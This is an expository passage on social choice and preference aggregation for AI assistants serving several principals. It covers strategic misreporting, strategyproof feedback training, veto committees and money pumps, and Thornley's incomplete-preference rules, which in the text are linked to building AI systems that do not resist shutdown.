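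The weighting does not stop the decoy D from helping C, however similar their descriptions are. If C and D share C's weight equally, C wins 61 per cent of its weighted comparisons and B 53 per cent. All twelve team members prefer C to D because D is the same holiday at a slightly higher price. B and C would tie, as they did before D appeared, only if the team were evenly split between C and D.

### False reports

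Principals can also change the scores by misreporting their preferences. On the team's original menu, one of the five who rank B over C over A can report B over A over C. C drops to 12 points, and B wins with 13. If all five do this, A rises to 15 and wins, even though they rank it last.

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this in general. A rule is *strategyproof* if no principal can gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a strategyproof rule picks one winner from the principals' rankings, and at least three options can win, the rule must be a dictatorship. This *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* assumes that principals may have any ranking, so it doesn't apply to the household setting its heating, where the rankings were single-peaked and choosing the median favorite is strategyproof.

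Principals who are asked for values instead of rankings have a reason to exaggerate. In the holiday example, where A, B and C tie at 16, principal 1 could make A win by claiming it is worth 12. If the assistant caps values at 10, principal 1 can claim that B is worth 10 instead of 6. B then wins with 20, which is better for principal 1 than an equal draw among the three plans. If the others exaggerate their middle plans too, all three plans tie again.

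### Learning from what people do for themselves

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* explores whether the way an AI system learns what people want can offer a way around Gibbard's result. In the main version of the game, several people first act for themselves while a robot watches. The robot infers what each person values and then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities. A person can still mislead it by acting as if they liked or disliked something more than they do. For one common learning method, the paper shows that a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration.

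The proposed defence is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. A person then weighs

β × (value of their own action) + (value of the robot's action)

where β measures how much the person's own result matters to them compared with the robot's. Suppose the assistant learns what its principals like from the trips they book for themselves. A principal with values of 10, 6 and 0 who books a trip they don't want, just to mislead the assistant, loses at least 4 on it and can gain at most 10 on the group holiday. Misleading the assistant therefore never pays if β is above 10/4, or 2.5, however the assistant combines what it learns.

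A smaller β still helps. The paper considers three people who vote for one of three options, with random tie-breaking. When only the group's result matters, a person's best vote depends on the others' votes for one third of that person's possible values. When the person's own action matters as much as the group's result, the fraction falls to one ninth.

However, such actions mainly reveal people's favorites. Plan D has the highest total in the holiday example but is nobody's favorite, so the assistant might never learn that people like it. The paper also describes a robot that works with people in turn and rewards each person only for options they haven't chosen before, so that they also reveal their lower-ranked choices. But a household that uses the shared assistant for every trip gives it few independent choices to learn from.

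### Strategic feedback in training

Annotators who understand how a developer combines their comparisons have similar reasons to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two responses. Annotator 1 cares only about a response's first feature and annotator 2 only about its second. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators report honestly, a wins with a total score of 1 to b's 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. Annotator 1 gains 0.25, and annotator 2 loses 0.5.

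Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single dishonest annotator can make a method of this kind perform almost arbitrarily badly. Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to lie, but with k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

One proposed compromise estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. An annotator whose value is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. If the available choices let every feature vary independently, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. But the method is guaranteed to come close to the best total only when there are many annotators, so the guarantee is weak for a household of three.

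Kim and colleagues require that no group can make its favorite option certain to win by misreporting its preferences, unless the group includes everyone. Choosing the option with the highest Borda score violates this condition, as do maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship and Kim and colleagues' own training method satisfy it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study *voting by issues*, which settles each question by a separate vote. It is strategyproof in their model, where a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Only the side a person takes on each question counts, so exaggerating has no effect. Random dictatorship has the same effect on average as one rule of this kind. Voting by issues can lose almost all of the achievable total utility when a few people care strongly and most others mildly disagree. The loss was limited in four datasets of real human choices, covering kidney allocation,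 food donations, chatbot answers and runaway-trolley dilemmas.

If an assistant treats each pair of holiday plans as a separate issue and lets the majority decide, it is protected against false reports, but the group's preferences can form a circle that a trader can exploit.

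## Does requiring everyone's consent protect the agent?

An assistant that adds up scores will make one principal worse off whenever the others gain enough. A stricter rule gives every principal a veto by letting the assistant change a booking only if at least one principal gains and none loses, after counting any fee.

### A group that stays where it is

Every swap this assistant accepts makes at least one principal better off and none worse off, so no trader can lead it through a series of swaps back to its original plan with less money. A trader can still charge a high price for a real improvement, but not so high that any principal ends up worse off.

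In the holiday example, the assistant accepts no swaps. Principal 1 vetoes the move from A to C, principal 3 vetoes C to B, and principal 2 vetoes B to A. Two principals oppose each move in the opposite direction.

The group now has *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. An unranked pair is different from a tie. If A and B were tied, making A a dollar cheaper would put it ahead. But an assistant that has booked B will still refuse A at the lower price, because a dollar does not make up for principal 2's loss.

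Whoever chooses the starting plan determines the holiday, as with the earlier assistant that kept its first booking. If the assistant has booked nothing, and all three principals prefer any of the plans to staying at home, it books the first plan it finds and never switches. A seller in this circle therefore wants to enter first under the consent rule, but last under pairwise majority voting.

The consent rule does prevent people from changing the result by dividing the principals into different subgroups. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) considers groups that first combine preferences within subgroups and then combine the results. With two options, only two rules give the same answer for every division into subgroups and also choose an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Each rule chooses one particular option whenever anyone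 strictly prefers it. If that option is the current booking, this is the consent rule.

### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), a forum post about how to model agents, uses a committee to show that an agent can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. One member wants pepperoni on their pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Both will trade a pizza with either topping alone for one with both, but they will not agree to trade one single topping for the other, whichever they start with.

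Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, even incomplete ones. Each member ranks the options, and the committee moves only when nobody objects. The smallest number of members that can reproduce the preferences is called their *order dimension*. A single complete ranking needs one member, while the pizza preferences need two.

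A committee of two could also produce the holiday preferences, which came from three people. If one member ranks the plans A over B over C and the other ranks them C over B over A, they disagree about every pair, so the committee refuses the same swaps. An outsider who sees only the assistant's choices among these plans can't tell how many principals it has.

A reader of the post asked what such an agent does if it has neither topping and must choose one. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine the choice, so it depends on how the system works internally.

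### Gains that vetoes prevent

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a committee with vetoes can miss gains that all its members want. They illustrate this with their own tastes in pizza:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose they hold a mushroom pizza and know that a trader will make these offers:

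```
Offer 1: swap mushroom for anchovy?
├─ no  → mushroom: David 1, John 2
└─ yes → Offer 2: swap anchovy for pepperoni?
         ├─ no  → anchovy: David 3, John 1
         └─ yes → pepperoni: David 2, John 3
```

John vetoes the first offer, so they keep the mushroom pizza, though both would have preferred pepperoni. If only John gave up his veto, David would veto the second offer and leave John with anchovy. To get pepperoni, they need a contract in which each gives up one veto.

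The contract has to reflect how often each offer comes up. Suppose John and David get one offer each evening. On one evening in four they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other three they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David would lose out. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, while David's promise to give up his takes effect with a probability of one third.

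| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Neither vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The randomised contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain 0.25 on average.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that gains like this push a committee towards a single utility function. The pressure exists whenever the group prefers one option to another but cannot rank a third against either. The three holiday plans meet this condition only once a fee is possible, because the group then prefers A for free to A with a fee but can't rank B against either.

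The holiday principals could also gain from an early agreement. Suppose the first booking is equally likely to be A, B or C, and plan D will then become available. With the values used earlier, keeping the first booking is worth an average of 5.33 to each principal, and D is worth 5.8. All three would therefore agree beforehand to switch to D. If they waited until the assistant had booked A, principal 1 would veto the switch, because A is worth 10 to them.

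Philosophers disagree about whether a single agent with incomplete preferences must prefer the randomised contract. On any evening, the contract either changes nothing or replaces one pizza with another that the committee can't rank against it. One principle, Statewise Maximality, therefore permits the committee to keep its vetoes. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject that principle in such cases. They argue that an agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, which the contract does. David and John don't need to settle this question, because each expects to gain by his own standards.

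But the members do need to agree on how likely the offers are. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that members with different beliefs may not find probabilities that suit them both, though bets or insurance might help. The members must also bargain over how to share the gains, and the argument depends on them reaching a deal.

### Thornley's alternative

The philosopher Elliott Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down. Commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, he says the agent misses out on pepperoni because it uses a short-sighted veto rule, which rejects an offer if any member prefers the current pizza, regardless of what offers may follow. An agent with the same incomplete preferences can use a better rule.

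Thornley had already argued that no theorem shows that incomplete preferences force an agent into a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which people often cite as proof, shows only that preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy certain axioms, including completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires complete preferences. He asks only that they contain no circle that includes a strict preference, and a group with vetoes meets that condition.

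Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole series of trades. The agent must not choose a series if another available one has a result at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest.

In the tree above, the rule excludes keeping mushroom, because accepting both offers leads to pepperoni. The agent must therefore accept the first offer, and may then stop at anchovy or continue to pepperoni. Neither result is dominated, so Thornley's rule avoids the loss without completing the agent's preferences.

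John has less reason to be satisfied. The assistant may stop at anchovy, which is worth 1 to him, when he could have kept mushroom, which is worth 2. If it chooses between anchovy and pepperoni with equal odds, his expected value is 2, the same as keeping mushroom. He would want the assistant to promise to go on to pepperoni, and David must not be able to cancel that promise once the anchovy pizza arrives. So when the assistant serves separate people, Thornley's rule needs something much like Wentworth and Lorell's contract. The assistant could ask for consent to the whole series of changes at the start, and consider only final results that nobody ranks below the current pizza. Pepperoni would then be the only acceptable change.

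Wentworth replied that even an agent that plans ahead may not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that it can use probabilities. Suppose the pepperoni offer has a one-half chance of following, and the assistant has promised to accept it. John then expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as he gets by keeping mushroom, while David expects 2.5. If the probability is lower, John should refuse. John also has to trust the assistant's forecast, and a trader who promises a second offer could disappear after the first.

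Thornley also points out that an agent that never learns of a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it. But he accepts a far-sighted designer could sometimes gain by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. This matters for a shared assistant, whose designer and principals can choose its rule before trading begins.

### What the agent has to remember

Thornley's approach also requires that an agent not choose something it considers worse than an option it turned down earlier. To follow this rule, the assistant must keep a record of earlier offers, like the log that limits losses in the simple money pump. When the principals cannot check every trade, they must trust the assistant to keep that record.

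Gustafsson makes the same objection here as he did to resolute choice, that past options are sunk costs. On that assumption, he constructs a money pump for incomplete preferences. The agent has A, cannot rank A against B even after small fees, and faces up to four choices:

1. Pay one fee to keep A and stop, or continue.
2. Pay two fees to keep A and stop, or continue.
3. Take B for free and stop, or continue.
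4. Keep A for free, or take B and pay one fee.

At the last choice, the agent might take either option, so continuing past the third choice could leave it with B and a fee. At the third choice, it would therefore take B for free. At the second choice, it cannot rank A with two fees against B, so it might pay the two fees. To avoid that risk, it pays one fee at the start, although it could have kept A for free.

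The pump fails against an assistant that always keeps its current booking when the principals disagree. This assistant predicts that it would keep A at the fourth choice, so it refuses every earlier offer. Gustafsson doubts that such a habit can make switching irrational, but a designer can program the habit in.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a planning rule similar to Thornley's avoids dominated plans, including under uncertainty. Petersen also shows that if the agent discovers further choices as it goes along, some of its preferences can remain incomplete however many choices it makes. Wentworth objected that once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. An arbitrary choice at the start could therefore lead a shared assistant to favor one principal through a whole series of trades, so the principals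 have good reason to agree on how the assistant makes that choice.

### Protection and deadlock

Requiring everyone's consent gives minorities strong protection. The setter who took $897 of the $900 travel budget began by offering principal 1 nothing, and principal 1 could have stopped the scheme with a veto. But a veto protects an unfair starting point equally well. If principal 1 began with the whole $900, the other two could not get any of it without principal 1's agreement.

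*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, makes joint approval the default when every relevant principal has a veto, such as when a purchase needs approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department. It treats acting on any one person's authority as unsafe unless the designer has explicitly allowed it. Joint approval would have protected the married couple from the earlier money pump, because the wife would have vetoed exchanging Y for Z.

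Joint approval can also prevent any decision. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asked six AI evaluators to judge six technical proposals, all of which met the basic requirements. The evaluators, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4, applied different standards, such as simplicity or the quality of a proof. When any evaluator could veto a proposal, the group accepted none. When the researchers averaged the evaluators' scores, it accepted all six. A compromise that counted only concrete, checkable objections accepted two, and three after one revision. These results come from a single run. The compromise also would not help a group choose a holiday, because "I dislike the beach" is a valid objection that can't be checked.

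If each principal has a separate agent, the agents may fail to agree even when their principals would. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of small language models try to agree on a number when no agent had a preference for any particular one. The groups succeeded in 41.6 per cent of runs, and success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Most of the failed runs ran out of time. The larger of the two models did much better, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. Adding even one agent that tried to obstruct the group made agreement much less likely.

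An assistant can return an unresolved choice to its principals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends incomplete preferences partly because an AI system that cannot rank its options takes no action and can defer to a person. But with several principals, deferring sends the question back to the people who disagree. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents with independent principals, lets them settle disputes by agreement, by a policy agreed in advance, or through an arbiter they have all accepted.

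### The price of a veto

A principal can also use a veto to demand payment. Suppose changing hotels would save principals 1 and 2 $100 each but cost principal 3 $50 in taxi fares. Any payment to principal 3 between $50 and $200 could leave all three better off. Principal 3 might claim that the move costs them $190 and demand that much, and the assistant can't easily tell whether the claim is honest. Paying would leave only $10 for the other two, but if they refuse, the group gives up a total gain of $150.

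Outsiders can exploit vetoes too. If all three principals wanted to leave their hotel, its owner could keep them there by paying one of them to object. Under majority voting, the owner would have to pay two.

Designers must also decide who has a veto and when to ask for consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of bystanders, who may be affected by an agent's actions without having dealt with it. It also warns that an agent may disclose someone's address to one restaurant before trying another. Asking for consent at every step would prevent some of these mistakes but interrupt the principals constantly, while asking only once could commit them to steps they hadn't foreseen.

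A less demanding rule limits how many options principals can veto. Under Hervé Moulin's *proportional veto* principle, a third of the group can rule out fewer than a third of the options. With four holiday plans, each of the three principals can rule out one. Principal 1 rules out C, principal 2 rules out A and principal 3 rules out B, which leaves D, the compromise that the maximal lottery never selected. If A, B and C are the only options, nobody can rule out a plan and the group's preferences remain circular.

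*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies several ways to ration blocking rights. One gives small groups vetoes in proportion to their size and gives groups close to half the population nearly as much power as a majority. The analysis assumes that people report their preferences truthfully, so it does not show how well such rules resist bluffing.

Rationed vetoes can still let through a Pareto-dominated option, though *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) proves that at least one undominated option always remains. A seller can also use up the vetoes by adding a bad plan. If all three principals rank a fifth plan last, each uses their only veto on it, so A, B and C return to the list alongside D. To prevent this, the assistant should delete Pareto-dominated plans before it counts the vetoes.
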